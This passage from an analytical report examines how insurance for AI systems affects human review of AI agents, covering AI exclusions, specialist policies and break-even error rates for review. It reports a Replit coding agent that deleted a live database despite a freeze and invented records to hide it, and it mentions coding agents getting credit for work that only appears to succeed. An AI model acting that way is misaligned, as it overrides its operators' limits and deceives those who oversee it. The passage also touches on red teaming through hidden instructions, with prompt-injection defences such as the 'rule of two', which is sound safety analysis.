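| Tesla's crash figure, with a driver watching | 52 percent | 2.1 times |
| IIHS, all police-reportable crashes | 68 percent | 3.1 times |
| IIHS, injury crashes | 81 percent | 5.3 times |
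| Swiss Re, injury claims | 92 percent | 12.5 times |

The last figure counts only harm that people claimed for. Travel is unlikely to grow twelvefold, so on Waymo's present record, extra driving would probably not cancel out the reduction in claims. Tesla's figure allows for much less extra driving, and it comes from the manufacturer.

Paying for insurance by the mile discourages some driving, because each extra trip adds to the bill, while under an ordinary annual policy it adds little or nothing. Lemonade's lower rate for automated miles weakens that effect. Lemonade also collects a premium on every mile, so it can make money while total crashes rise, as long as its price covers the claims. Under the British Act, by contrast, the government's safety principles must aim for safer roads overall as well as cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

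### Why driving came first

The crash record of human drivers gave insurers an unusually good standard for judging driverless cars. In the areas that IIHS studied, human drivers were involved in about 900,000 police-reported crashes between 2021 and 2024, enough to measure their crash rate very precisely. Crashes are also hard to hide. Federal investigators opened an inquiry when a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. After a cyberattack, by contrast, lawyers may make sure that nobody writes a report.

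A single crash usually injures only a few people, and an insurer can estimate what it will cost. Most crashes are also independent, because one driver's mistake in Phoenix does not cause another in Austin. Automation weakens that last advantage for insurers, because a faulty software update could make thousands of cars drive worse at once.

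## Business insurance for AI: exclusions and specialist cover

Car insurers can count crashes per mile because a car does one job, but an AI system in an office might both draft contracts and approve refunds. The company using it often has no insurance policy that mentions AI, so any losses fall on policies written for other purposes. During 2026 American insurers won permission to exclude AI from many of those policies, while a few specialists sold cover written for it.

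### Silent cover

Most sizable companies hold several liability policies. Commercial general liability pays when a company injures people, damages property or commits certain wrongs in its advertising, such as libel. Errors and omissions cover (E&O) pays for mistakes in professional or technical services. Other policies cover claims against directors, employment disputes and cyberattacks. A policy that does not mention AI may still cover losses that AI causes, which is known as silent cover. For example, if a company's chatbot gives a client bad advice and the E&O policy does not mention AI, the insurer will probably have to treat the claim like one about bad advice from an employee.

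Trout and colleagues, three of whom work for the broker Aon, cite an Aon estimate that silent cover made up more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. AI agents are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. Nobody can have measured the figure precisely, because insurers seldom ask customers how they use AI. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London market in 2025, it warned that their answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data in most cases", according to CSIS. It is safer to read the estimate as "nearly all", which is plausible because so few policies mention AI.

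Silent cover gives a company very little reason to supervise its AI. The insurer set the premium without asking about the system, so the premium stays the same if the company stops having a person check the system's work. Keeping the check saves the company nothing on its premium, at least until it makes a claim, just as the fully insured company gained nothing from an $80 precaution.

Underwriters, who decide which risks to accept and at what price, may also be too relaxed about AI risk. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey said it had mature governance for autonomous agents. Adequate management is a lower standard than mature governance, so the surveys conflict less than Trout and colleagues suggest.

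### What the new exclusion removes

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that most American general liability insurers build on. In July 2025 it published exclusions for generative AI, which insurers could attach to policies from January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. One narrower form removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and another applies to harm from finished products and completed work.

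According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, ISO defines generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses", including text, images, audio, video and code. Trout and colleagues find the definition workable for an exclusion but point out that it treats a chatbot that answers and then waits the same as an agent that acts for hours.

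The definition may also cover systems that few people would call generative. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI*, gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes a whole production run of defective parts. The system only accepts or rejects parts, but an insurer could argue that accepting a part is a "response". Lyons expects a new generation of disputes over what the exclusions cover.

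The phrase "arising out of" matters at least as much as the definition. If a contractor uses AI for one cost estimate, does the rest of the job by ordinary methods, and the estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the whole claim (Rosanes 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). The exclusion applies regardless of how much of the work AI did or whether a person checked it. A company that reviews every AI output loses the same cover as one that reviews none, so the exclusion gives companies no reason to review AI output.

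The table shows how CG 40 47 would probably affect some typical losses, assuming no other exclusion applies.

| What goes wrong | Would general liability have paid before? | Would it pay with CG 40 47? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives wrong instructions for a heater, which starts a fire in a customer's home | Yes | No |
| An AI-written advertisement libels a competitor | Yes | No |
| An AI agent pays the wrong supplier | No | No |
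| An AI hiring tool discriminates against applicants | No | No |

The last two losses fall under other kinds of policy, so the ISO exclusion does not affect them. Much of the damage an office agent can do is financial. For such losses, changes to E&O, crime and cyber policies matter more than the ISO exclusion, which has attracted most of the attention.

Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, reports that several insurers have added "absolute" AI exclusions to policies for directors' liability and employment claims. Cyber policies are still the most stable source of cover, although insurers have begun rewriting some of them for AI agents. Fenwick warns that each policy may now cover only part of a loss, and that a company may discover the gap only when it claims.

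The insurer W.R. Berkley has an absolute exclusion for any "actual or alleged" use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". Read literally, it would apply if a supplier used AI without the customer's knowledge, or if a plaintiff alleged, even wrongly, that AI was involved.

### How many policies have changed?

CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed AI exclusions with state regulators in 2026. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed by April, and The Information reported that month that regulators had approved more than 80 percent of the requests. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, found 4,078 filing records across 49 states and the District of Columbia by the end of July, 2,369 of them in force, up from none in the middle of 2025.

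These figures are weak evidence of how many customers have lost cover. An insurer that files one exclusion in fifty jurisdictions creates fifty records, and it can then leave the exclusion out of every policy it sells. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. The "thousands" in the title of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, comes from the count of filings, which is not enough to support the claim.

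Insurance lawyers expect insurers to start using the exclusions soon, but their extent may not be clear until more policies come up for renewal, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Most business policies last a year, so an exclusion that took effect in July 2026 might not reach a given customer until the following summer.

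By the autumn, trade reporters were writing that insurers had begun to exclude AI from commercial policies. Recamara (2026), in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*, reported that brokers were urging businesses to check whether their policies still covered AI. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported in November that most businesses had not checked. Neither article gives the number of policies that insurers have changed.

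### The Geneva Association's assessment

Insurers are backing away from AI risk because litigation over generative AI has grown quickly and because one model may serve thousands of their customers, so a single defect could produce claims from all of them. The most systematic account of these difficulties is a report by the Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's international think tank, first published in October 2025. It rated generative AI against Baruch Berliner's nine criteria for an insurable risk.

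By CSIS's count, generative AI violated three of the nine criteria, strained five and had little difficulty with one. It violated the three because the largest possible loss was too big, the average loss was too big, and customers knew far more about their AI systems than insurers could find out.

The first two problems concern the size of losses. CSIS illustrates the range with Air Canada, which lost 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot invented a refund policy, and Anthropic, which agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An insurer can predict very little about the next loss from an average of such different ones. The comparison exaggerates the problem for ordinary businesses, though, because Anthropic's settlement concerned how it obtained material to build its models, a risk that an airline buying a chatbot does not face.

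The third problem is information. The Geneva Association worries about moral hazard, because an insured company might neglect its AI system, and about *adverse selection*, where the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy. Its survey of 600 business insurance buyers in six countries found some evidence of adverse selection. Companies that used generative AI most often, or had already suffered a severe failure, were more willing to pay for cover.

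Insurers have too few past claims today, but the Geneva Association expects claims to become frequent enough in the medium term. More claims will help insurers price the ordinary mistakes of chatbots and agents, but won't help much with the largest possible loss. Traditional AI, built for one narrow task, meets the assessment's criteria fairly well, and Waymo's claims record is consistent with that.

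The Geneva Association calls its ratings "inherently subjective", and they apply to generative AI as a whole. The worst loss from a system that summarises documents for one law firm is much smaller than the worst loss from an agent that trades shares. The ratings are therefore better evidence that insurers cannot cover every use of AI under one policy at one price, and weaker evidence that they cannot cover a particular use.

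The same report adapts a chart from Aon that sets 14 kinds of AI loss against eight kinds of policy. CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded and treats the chart as evidence that insurers are retreating. But Aon's chart dates from 2023, two years before ISO wrote its exclusions. Many of the 90 combinations would also be uncovered without AI. For example, a policy for employment disputes does not pay for patent infringement.

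### Does losing cover stop companies from using AI?

CSIS argues that "for many, perhaps most" American businesses, an activity they cannot insure is "effectively prohibited". If so, the exclusions should already be a powerful restraint on AI. CSIS also warns that, in the worst case, a lack of insurance could halt AI adoption.

The survey result most often cited in support comes from the consultancy BCG. In the World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026), 60 percent of chief executives say they have deliberately slowed AI projects because they worried about errors and malfunctions. Trout and colleagues connect this to the Geneva Association's finding that more than 90 percent of companies want insurance for generative AI, and call the match "no coincidence". But a company may fear errors whether or not it is insured. Insurance might calm that fear, but BCG's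 survey did not measure its effect.

The 60 percent may even be good news for safety. They slowed down because they feared their systems would make mistakes, as careful companies should. Insurance would enable autonomy if it led them to speed up before the systems improved.

Other evidence weighs against the CSIS claim. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than 60 percent of medium-sized and large companies believed their existing policies already covered generative AI. In 2025 many were probably right, because of silent cover. Exclusions could not have deterred these companies, since they thought they were insured.

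Many companies have since lost cover without noticing, according to the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026). Kenneally's company aims to sell underwriters the evidence they need to price AI, so its business depends partly on insurers' uncertainty, but Kenneally's account agrees with what brokers and lawyers report. An exclusion that a company does not know about cannot make it more careful or lead it to use less AI. The exclusion only changes who pays after an accident, and if the company cannot pay, the victim bears the loss.

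The Geneva Association also asked companies what made generative AI hard to introduce. The most common answers were a shortage of skilled staff (36.5 percent) and poor data (34.2 percent). The survey didn't offer lack of insurance as an answer, so it couldn't show how many companies saw that as a problem. Some companies cited the cost of running the systems or resistance from colleagues, and 14 percent reported no serious difficulty. BCG similarly concluded from its own survey of 152 chief executives that companies were struggling with "execution". In a separate BCG survey, 61 percent of chief executives said their boards were rushing AI.

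Spending on AI and use of it have continued to rise. Trout and colleagues report that companies' spending on advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025. Among building and trade contractors, the share reporting a measurable business effect from AI rose from 17 percent in 2025 to 38 percent in 2026, while insurers were filing exclusions for the policies that contractors buy. The filings did not deter contractors, but probably few had renewed onto the new terms by then, so the increase does not show how they would behave if they knew they had no cover.

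CSIS itself provides the best evidence against its claim. AI developers usually cap what they owe a business customer at the fees paid over the previous twelve months, except for some copyright claims. Under such a cap, a company that spends $100,000 a year on a model could recover at most $100,000 from the developer, even if a faulty answer cost it $10 million. CSIS reports that large companies routinely accept terms for AI that they would refuse from any other kind of supplier, because the alternative is to do without it. They are knowingly taking on a large liability, and many will have no insurance policy that clearly covers it.

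The American companies did not need insurance to adopt AI. In the Geneva Association's report, however, a contributor from the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine says that some Japanese firms avoid risky uses of generative AI even when they could buy insurance, because they prefer to see what other firms do first.

CSIS may still be right about some businesses. Its best argument is that many companies refuse to deal with suppliers who cannot prove they are insured. If a hospital required its software vendors to carry E&O insurance that covers AI, a small vendor whose insurer had excluded AI would lose the contract, just as oil terminals turn away tankers without liability cover. But customers would have to start asking about AI specifically. A standard certificate of insurance normally lists the policy and its limits, and a vendor with a sweeping AI exclusion could still produce one.

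The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, estimates that the United States could lose some $200 billion of economic output over a decade if insurers do not do their part. AIUC started with an International Monetary Fund forecast that AI would raise American output by up to 5.4 percent over ten years, worth nearly $2 trillion. It then lowered the country's score on the Fund's AI readiness index and reduced the gain in proportion, by about a tenth. The estimate depends on how far AIUC chose to lower the score, because it did not observe any company that held back for lack of insurance.

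### Specialist policies

A few insurers offer affirmative cover, meaning they name AI losses in the policy and charge for them. Some add AI to existing cyber or liability policies, often with a lower limit for AI losses than for other losses. Others sell a separate policy.

| Seller | What it covers | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model that misses an agreed accuracy or error rate | On sale since 2018, for a defined use of the model |
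| Armilla | Poor performance, false outputs, breaches of regulation | Up to $25 million per customer |
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million per customer |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI, including injury, copyright and data leaks | On sale since January 2026, mainly to companies using other firms' AI |
| CFC | AI losses under seven existing types of policy | Wording added in June 2026 |
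| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, unlicensed data, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies with their own generative models |

AXA XL covers companies that run their own models and excludes those that use a service such as ChatGPT. Testudo planned to do the opposite, and said it would not yet insure companies that sell AI products or modify a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others build on). AXA XL may have made its choice because an insurer can inspect a model more easily when the customer controls it, but most businesses use somebody else's model.

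Coverage limits of $25 million or $50 million would cover most mistakes by a customer service chatbot. Trout and colleagues say these limits are between a tenth and a hundredth of what the largest companies will want, and describe the policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow. They also recommend that insurers exclude failures of the underlying foundation model for now, to avoid paying thousands of claims at once. Customers would then have no cover for mistakes caused by the model, even ones they could neither foresee nor prevent.

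More than two thirds of the companies in the Geneva Association's survey said they would pay at least 10 percent more for insurance that covered generative AI. The Geneva Association itself advises caution about this result, since saying so did not commit the companies to buying anything. The figure also looks less generous when compared with the policy limits.

Suppose a company spends $200,000 a year on insurance and would pay another $20,000 for AI cover. In the earlier example, an insurer charged $300 to cover an expected loss of $200. At that rate, $20,000 would cover an expected loss of about $13,300, equivalent to a 1 in 1,900 chance each year of a $25 million claim. If the true chance were 1 in 200, the premium would have to be $187,500, nearly doubling the company's insurance bill. Without years of claims data, an insurer cannot easily tell those two chances apart. Low limits and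 narrow wording are an easy way to reduce its losses if it guesses wrong.

### What insurers ask about an agent

Whether affirmative cover restrains autonomy depends on what the insurer requires of the system. The policies on sale differ a great deal.

Munich Re's aiSure pays out if an AI model does worse than a target agreed with the customer, such as an error rate of 2 percent. Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring it, much as its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler inspected boilers before insuring them. The customer still bears the losses from errors within the 2 percent, so it has some reason to catch them. But a lender could meet an accuracy target whether or not a person reads each application, and it has less need of that person if it can recover its losses when the model performs badly.

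Testudo, by contrast, promised customers no invasive or lengthy audits. That suits a business that only uses AI supplied by others and could not open the model for inspection anyway. Cyber insurers have also been reluctant to test customers' systems. Testudo collects information on AI lawsuits, which may help it price the risk but does not show which customers monitor their systems carefully.

AIUC goes further than either. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, describes it as a company that both certifies AI agents and insures them. Its standard is called AIUC-1. Trout and colleagues offer the best guide to what strict cover could look like. They say an insurer in this position should find out whether an agent recommends actions or carries them out, how much a person oversees it, and how open-ended its task is. The insurer should also check which systems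 the agent can reach, and whether the insured company keeps logs and can undo a bad update.

Some of these checks would limit autonomy directly. Under a security practice called the "rule of two", an agent should have at most two of three risky abilities: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and communicating with the outside world or making important changes. A customer service agent that reads emails from strangers and looks up customer accounts would then need a person or another system to approve refunds. An instruction hidden in an email could not make the agent send money to a thief.

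Limiting an agent's permissions also works when the agent ignores its instructions. Trout and colleagues mention a coding agent from Replit that was told to freeze all changes but deleted a live database anyway, then invented about 4,000 records to hide it. A company could truthfully state on an insurance form that it had told the agent not to touch the database. An insurer would learn much more by asking whether the agent was technically able to delete it.

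Trout and colleagues would also like to see how often reviewers overrule an agent, which would help an insurer tell whether reviewers read what they approve. If a reviewer has approved all of the last 10,000 payments, either the agent made no mistakes or the reviewer was not paying attention. An insurer could find out which by inserting a few deliberately wrong payments.

They also recommend tests. Performance evaluations measure how well the agent does its normal work. In *red teaming*, testers try to make it misbehave, for example by hiding instructions in a document. In *chaos testing*, they break one part of a system of agents to see whether the failure spreads. Some standards for agents require technical tests every quarter, because the underlying models change so often that an annual questionnaire might describe a system the company has already replaced.

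These are mostly recommendations for underwriters, not terms that customers already accept. Beazley, another insurer, does ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover, according to CSIS. Those questions fall well short of testing the agent.

Competition may also weaken strict terms. Trout and colleagues hope that shared standards will stop insurers from undercutting one another. Cyber insurers eventually agreed to require multi-factor authentication, but only after large losses from ransomware.

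A certificate does not limit autonomy by itself. Trout and colleagues point out that a certified agent trading shares on its own poses a very different risk from one summarising documents, even if both use the same model and safeguards. They want underwriters to charge the two differently. The brokerage could still have its certificate, pay the higher premium and let the agent trade without asking anyone. In Cooter's terms, the premium would be a price. Only a rule that the insurer would not waive, such as a cap on the size of trade an agent can make without approval, would act as a sanction.

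Someone has to enforce such a rule. Armilla is a *managing general agent*, a firm that selects and prices customers on behalf of the insurers who pay the claims. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers make better inspectors than independent auditors because insurers lose money when their inspections are wrong. Managing general agents usually earn a commission on each premium, though some also share in the profits. An agent paid mainly by commission has less to lose from a lenient inspection than Hartford had from missing a crack in a boiler.

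### Faster adoption as the aim

AIUC sells this cover and regards faster adoption of AI as one of the main benefits. Trout and colleagues call insurance the "great enabler" and say that affirmative cover will give companies the confidence to deploy advanced AI widely. CSIS, which doesn't sell insurance, takes much the same view. It wants insurance to accelerate AI and fears that the United States is falling behind China.

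China is the clearest case of a government using insurance to spread AI. In March 2026 four Chinese government bodies issued guidelines that made AI a priority for specialised insurance and called for reserves to support it. The state-controlled insurer PICC had already piloted cover for copyright and reputational claims over AI-generated content. CSIS reports that Chinese technology insurance premiums grew about 44 percent in 2025, roughly six times as fast as insurance premiums overall. But premiums only measure how much companies spent on insurance, and nobody has shown that the cover led them to use more AI or to supervise it less.

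AIUC and CSIS both want adoption to come with safeguards. They argue that insurers will demand good practice in return for cover, and that safer systems will then spread because they are safer. Trout and colleagues cite the Underwriters Laboratories mark as a precedent. Whether the same happens with AI agents depends on the policy terms, and insurers who want to sell more policies have reasons to make those terms easy to meet.

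The standards could also change what companies owe when an agent does harm. Trout and colleagues hope that a good standard will help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. A company found to have taken reasonable care would owe nothing for its remaining accidents, like Shavell's careful drivers. American courts usually treat compliance with an industry standard as evidence of care, not proof, so a certificate would not give complete protection. But suppose it persuaded courts most of the time, and a certified agent still made one harmful mistake in every 10,000 actions. The company and its insurer would rarely pay for those mistakes. Premiums would fall, and the company could let the agent take a million actions instead of 10,000 with little increase in its expected liability. About 100 people would be harmed instead of one, and most of them would bear the loss themselves.

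## When insured automation costs less than human review

A company with an insured AI agent still has to decide whether to pay people to check the agent's work. If the premium depends on the agent's error rate, each error that reviewers prevent lowers the premium, and the company can weigh that saving against the reviewers' wages. As the agent improves, reviewers have fewer errors to catch, but checking each task costs as much as before.

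### The break-even error rate

Review is worth buying when

error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch × insured cost per error > price of a review

where the insured cost per error is what one more expected error adds to the premium.

Suppose a company's agent decides 100,000 refund requests a year, and each error leads to $400 in claims on average. The insurer charges 1.5 times the expected loss, as in the earlier example, so each additional expected error adds $600 to the premium. A human review costs $2 and catches 80 percent of errors. Reviewing a request that contains an error therefore saves an average of $480 in premium, and review pays for itself if more than 1 request in 240, or about 0.42 percent, contains an error.

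If the agent gets 0.2 percent of requests wrong, insurance without review is much cheaper.

| | Review | Premium | Total cost | Errors that reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured autonomy | $0 | $120,000 | $120,000 | 200 |
| Review of every request, plus insurance | $200,000 | $24,000 | $224,000 | 40 |

If the agent's error rate were 1 percent, the company would keep its reviewers, because insurance alone would cost $600,000, compared with $320,000 with review. The reviewers would miss 200 errors. When the error rate falls to 0.2 percent and the company drops review, 200 errors still reach customers. The agent makes one-fifth as many errors, but the improvement only lowers the company's costs.

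In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) finds a similar pattern in a model of workers who decide how long to check an AI's draft. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and a missed error takes 600 minutes to deal with later, checking saves time only when more than 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error. Above that rate, a worker who knows how often the AI errs spends less time checking as the AI improves, and errors still get through in 0.85 percent of drafts. Fewer errors get through only once the AI's error rate falls below that threshold and the worker stops checking.

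Both calculations depend on knowing the error rate. By Lijo's method, the refund company would need about 720 checked requests in a row without an error to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.42 percent. An agent with a true rate of 0.2 percent has about a one in four chance of passing that test, and the company may have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changes. Underestimating the rate can let errors through. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer was checking briefs that each contained nine figures. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafting model made errors at a tenth of its true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, instead of none.

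### Harm that nobody claims for

The company's calculation counts only the errors that lead to claims. Suppose each wrong decision does $1,500 of harm on average, but the insurer receives claims for only $400 of it, because some customers never discover the mistake, some give up on complaining, and some suffer losses that no court would make the company pay for.

Reviewing every request costs $200,000 and prevents 160 errors, which would have caused $240,000 of harm. Review therefore leaves society $40,000 better off but the company $104,000 worse off, so the company drops it. Customers then bear $220,000 of uncompensated harm a year, compared with $44,000 under review.

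| Whose costs count | Cost of one error | Error rate below which review stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| The company, when victims claim $400 | $600 with loading | 0.42 percent |
| Everyone, leaving out the insurer's loading | $1,500 | 0.17 percent |
| The company, if victims claimed all $1,500 | $2,250 with loading | 0.11 percent |

When the error rate is between 0.17 and 0.42 percent, human review saves society more than it costs, but the company spends less without it. At an error rate of 0.2 percent, the company would keep its reviewers if victims claimed for all their harm, because insured autonomy would cost $450,000 and review $290,000.

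If every victim claimed, dropping review could also be the efficient choice. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, reviewing every request would cost $200,000 and prevent 80 errors that would have caused $120,000 of harm. Compensating the victims instead would cost less and leave them no worse off financially. Someone who thinks people are owed a human decision would still object, as Cooter's distinction between prices and sanctions suggests.

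Companies may even check too much. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models owners who pay for hidden tests, which make it harder for a coding agent to get credit for work that only appears to succeed. In the model, when firms do not share a common risk, society would gain if they all cut this testing slightly. A shared risk makes testing more valuable. Even when more testing alone would not help, society gains if firms move a little of their spending from AI capacity to testing. The refund company's customers, however, bear most of the harm, so its own costs are a poor guide to how much it should check.

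### What insurance changes

A company could drop review without insurance. If it were solvent and considered only average losses, it would pay $400 per error instead of $600, so it would stop reviewing once the error rate fell below 0.63 percent. A premium that follows the error rate keeps reviewers employed longer because the loading makes each error more expensive.

Insurance encourages autonomy mainly by removing the fear of a year with unusually large losses. Suppose that, on average, one of the 200 errors costs $50,000 and the other 199 cost $150 each, so the mean is still about $400. The company would have at least three $50,000 losses in roughly one year in twelve. A small company might pay for review to make such a year less likely, even though dropping review would save $136,000 on average. Once an insurer covers the large losses, the company no longer needs review to guard against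 them, and dropping it saves $104,000.

All of this assumes that the premium falls when the company has people review the agent's work. Under silent cover, or a policy priced by revenue, it does not, so the company could drop review even for an agent with a high error rate.

### Pricing each job

Computer scientists have tried to calculate which of an agent's jobs people should review. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that failure "need not be eliminated before use" if companies can measure the risk and insure it. They support human review where it reduces losses but object to keeping human sign-off by default so that someone can be blamed.

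Their method starts with the agent's *trace*, the log of its actions. It scores each action by how hard it is to undo, so reading a file scores 0, sending an email 0.8 and permanently deleting data 1. It then considers how much the action could affect and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss. Combining these scores with the value of the customer's assets gives an expected claim for the job. The premium is

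premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases

where θ is an ordinary loading, set at 5 percent, and λ is the extra charge for tail risk, which they vary between 0 and 1.

In one worked example, an agent fixes how a program reads dates and then updates a live database. Six of its ten actions only read files. Its estimated chance of failure rises from 6 to 23 percent when it changes the live data without a trial run. The expected loss is $6,453, and the average of the worst cases is about $18,300. With λ at 0.3 and a $50 fee, the premium is $12,324.

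Xu and colleagues' rule for intervening applies the break-even condition to a single job. Someone should review the action, or the system should stop it or run it in a test environment, if the intervention lowers the expected claim by at least as much as it costs. In their model, an engineer's review costs $80, so reviewing the database update would pay for itself if it prevented just over 1 percent of the expected loss.

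They first tried the method on 25,000 synthetic jobs for four types of customer, whose average assets ranged from $2,000 to $250,000. An insurer that charged a single price for the AI product mispriced each job by an average of $17,700. Pricing from the trace and the customer's circumstances cut the average error to $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, while some financial companies underpaid by as much as $55,000. The low-risk customers would leave, and the insurer would have to keep raising the price for those who stayed.

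Xu and colleagues found that better pricing did not change the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases, which the table shows. They tested this on 1,000 real traces from coding agents, assigning each a dollar loss by fixed rules. The table's figure for pricing alone is calculated from the 72 percent reduction they report.

| Method | Jobs with an intervention | Average of the worst 5 percent |
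|---|---|---|
| Accurate pricing only | None | About $11,000 |
| Intervene whenever the agent uses a dangerous type of tool | 25.7 percent | $5,018 |
| Intervene when a panel of AI reviewers recommends it | 51.3 percent | About $3,100 |
| Intervene when it saves more than it costs | 18.8 percent | $3,069 |

Even if an insurer knew exactly what an agent's mistakes would cost, customers could still face as many mistakes as before. The insurer reduces harm only if it uses that information to require checks on the agent's work.

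### What the simulation assumes

Xu and colleagues had no insurance claims data, so they assumed that a failure costs $501,000 on average in financial work, $24,300 in coding and $4,100 in document work. They compared these amounts with 31 public cases, from Air Canada's chatbot to a $2.3 billion cyberattack on a payments company. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which shows that the rules are reasonable but not that the dollar amounts are right. Xu and colleagues present the results as a ranking of policies, not as rates an insurer could charge.

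The $569 result also depends a lot on how the synthetic jobs were built. Each job had a true chance of failure, and its trace was generated from that chance with some noise added, so the traces were bound to be informative. On 5,000 real coding traces, the method's score was much worse at telling failures from successes. Given one of each, it would rank the failure as riskier about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The method may still choose well which jobs to review, because it also uses the value of the assets at stake, which an insurer can find out without a prediction.

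Pricing left the tail unchanged because customers in the simulation never become more careful when their premium rises. Real customers sometimes do, as when Michigan's fuel tank owners replaced old tanks. The benefit of review is also an assumption, since each intervention in the model prevents a preset share of the loss. The 72 percent reduction would be smaller if real reviewers missed more.

The rule's most serious limitation is that it counts only what the insurer would pay. Applied to the refund company, it would end review at an error rate of 0.2 percent, as the company did. The rule also reduces the expected claim when the log would not clearly show that the agent was at fault, so actions whose harm is hard to trace get less review, even though their victims are the least likely to be paid.

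### Only agents with a defined role

Xu and colleagues claim that insurers can cover an AI agent only in a defined role, with a fixed type of task and limited permissions. The same model might be harmless on a test system but cause ruinous losses in a bank. A narrow role produces jobs that an insurer can compare, and Xu and colleagues prove that the more features a price must account for, the more past jobs an insurer needs to set it. A defined role also lets a claims adjuster check whether the agent was doing what the policy covered. Xu and colleagues exclude agents that set their own goals or improve themselves, and say that fair prices for single jobs would still not protect an insurer from a fault that all its customers share.

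The proof shows that, with enough data, limiting an agent's role is sufficient for this kind of pricing to work. It does not show that insurers will refuse to cover agents with broader roles, and under silent cover they already carry the risk of general-purpose agents without pricing it. But if insurers did insist on defined roles, companies would have to restrict what their agents can do, which would restrain even agents that nobody reviews.

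Tail risk could also keep human reviewers employed. With λ at 0.3, premiums covered claims and administration in only 23.8 percent of simulated periods. At 1.0 they did so in 79.8 percent, but fewer customers could afford them. If the refund company's insurer had to charge three times the expected loss instead of 1.5 times, insured autonomy would cost $240,000, almost as much as review at $248,000. At the highest tail charge, 51.5 percent of simulated jobs were worth insuring without intervention, and 67.5 percent were with the best intervention. Reviewing the riskiest actions can therefore make more jobs worth insuring, as inspection did for boilers.

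### What review costs

At $30 an hour, $2 buys about four minutes of a person's time, which might be enough to check a refund. Xu and colleagues assume that a review costs between $20 and $220, based on American wages. Professional work can take much longer to review than a refund. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, values each task by its usual completion time and the median wage for the job. Lijo reports from its figures that an expert needs an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. OpenAI announced that AI could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but when an expert reviewed each attempt and redid the failures, the speedup with GPT-5 was only 1.12 to 1.39 times.

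At $50 an hour, 109 minutes of review costs about $91. If an error led to $400 in claims, review would save money only if the AI got at least 19 percent of tasks wrong. If an error led to $50,000 in claims, review would save money at any error rate above 0.15 percent. A company whose insurer charges for errors therefore has good reason to have experts review the few decisions where an error could lead to large claims, and very little reason to have them review the others.

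Checking an AI's work can take longer than doing the work without it. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend more time editing AI-drafted replies to patients than they would spend writing the replies themselves. The researchers built a tool that compares AI drafts with real replies, and analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. When editing takes longer, not using the AI makes more sense than reviewing its drafts. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that software companies often budget for AI licences before they budget for people to verify the resulting code, so work piles up at the checking stage.

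Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the gap between the cost of automating a task and the cost of checking the result to widen, because more computing power makes automation cheaper while checking depends on human time. Companies would then find it rational to deploy unverified systems, keeping the gains and leaving others with much of the risk. They would also hire fewer beginners, so fewer people would gain the experience needed to check an AI's work. Insuring the results would become one of the few services that are still scarce and valuable. The argument is theoretical and depends on checking staying expensive.

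### How many errors reviewers catch

The refund example assumed that reviewers catch 80 percent of errors, but most recent measurements are far lower. The largest study comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's coding agent, which used to ask users to approve individual actions. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

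Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. But real users also approve 97 percent of these requests, and 62 percent have at some point bypassed them or told the agent to stop asking before it runs commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. That change ended the review of single actions for many users, with no insurer involved.

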